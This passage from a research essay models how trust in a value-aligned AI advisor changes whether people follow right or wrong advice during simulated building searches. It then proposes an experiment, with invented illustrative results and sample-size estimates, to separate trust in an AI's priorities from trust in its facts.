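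Bhat and colleagues' model of behaviour gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. In the model, she accepts advice with probability $t$, her level of trust, and otherwise chooses for herself. The table uses the average trust from their experiment, 0.42 without alignment and 0.65 with it, and keeps $\kappa$ at 1.

| Advice | Chance she would choose this unaided | Chance she accepts at $t = 0.42$ | Chance she accepts at $t = 0.65$ |
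|---|---|---|---|
| Use the robot (right) | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Walk in (wrong) | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The extra trust makes her 3 percentage points more likely to follow right advice and 20 points more likely to follow wrong advice. She usually makes the right choice without help, so right advice has few mistakes to correct, while wrong advice could change many right choices. In this model, the extra trust helps her only if the machine's advice is right more than 88% of the time, which is how often she chooses correctly on her own at this door.

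The model assumes that trusting the machine's priorities leads people to trust its facts. A careful searcher might trust its priorities but still check its scans. Raees and Papangelis warn that people may put great trust in a system that aligns with them without assessing its advice, but they raise this as a possibility, not a result. None of the alignment experiments above deliberately gave people wrong facts from an aligned machine, so they can't show which kind of searcher is more common.

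Other changes that make advice more acceptable have had this effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time. With one version of the interface, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another version, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice and overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice. Over 100 decisions, people using the second version would follow about seven more pieces of correct advice and two more pieces of wrong advice. The change is worthwhile only if following wrong advice is less than about three and a half times as bad as rejecting correct advice.

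### A design that would detect it

An experiment could separate trust in the machine's priorities from trust in its facts by testing the two at different buildings. The researcher would first measure how much weight each participant gives to health, then randomly assign half the participants to a machine that gives it the same weight and half to a machine that gives it a different weight.

In the first stage, participants search 20 simulated buildings where the two machines give different advice. For a searcher with a weight of 0.8 and a misaligned machine with 0.6, the advice differs when a building's reading is between 0.25 and 0.67. Both machines display accurate scans, so participants can see that only the priorities differ. The researcher doesn't reveal what was inside the buildings until the end of the experiment, because participants would otherwise trust the bolder machine less whenever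 someone got hurt.

In the second stage, participants search 40 buildings where the threat probability is close to 0.1 or 0.9, so the two machines would give the same advice if their data were correct. At 10 of these buildings, chosen at random, both machines have the same outdated scan and give the same wrong advice. Participants also see a recent photograph of each door, which an attentive person could use to discover the error. They choose once before the advice and once after.

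Since both groups get identical advice in the second stage, any difference in how often they follow it must come from what they learned about the machine's priorities in the first. The results might look like one of these invented examples:

| Follow right advice: misaligned / aligned | Follow wrong advice: misaligned / aligned | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 80% | 20% / 20% | Alignment helps people use good advice |
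| 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | Alignment makes people more deferential in general |
| 70% / 70% | 20% / 30% | Alignment only makes people miss more errors |

With the results in the second row, each participant in the aligned group would follow right advice three more times and wrong advice one more time. That could still leave her worse off. By the searcher's weights, she loses 1.2 units by using the robot needlessly at a reading of 0.1, so avoiding that mistake three times avoids a loss of 3.6. She loses 5.2 by walking in once at a reading of 0.9 when she should have used the robot.

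The experiment would have to be much larger than most of those above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in following wrong advice, the researcher needs about 290 decisions in each group if the decisions are independent. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so ten decisions from one participant give less information than ten from different people. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, each group would need about 80 people making ten decisions each.

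A third stage could test delegation. Participants would choose whether to hand the last 20 buildings to the machine, and the researcher would record injuries and time either way. The researcher would also test the machine alone and a separate group of people without a machine on the same buildings, to show whether those who delegated were right to do so.
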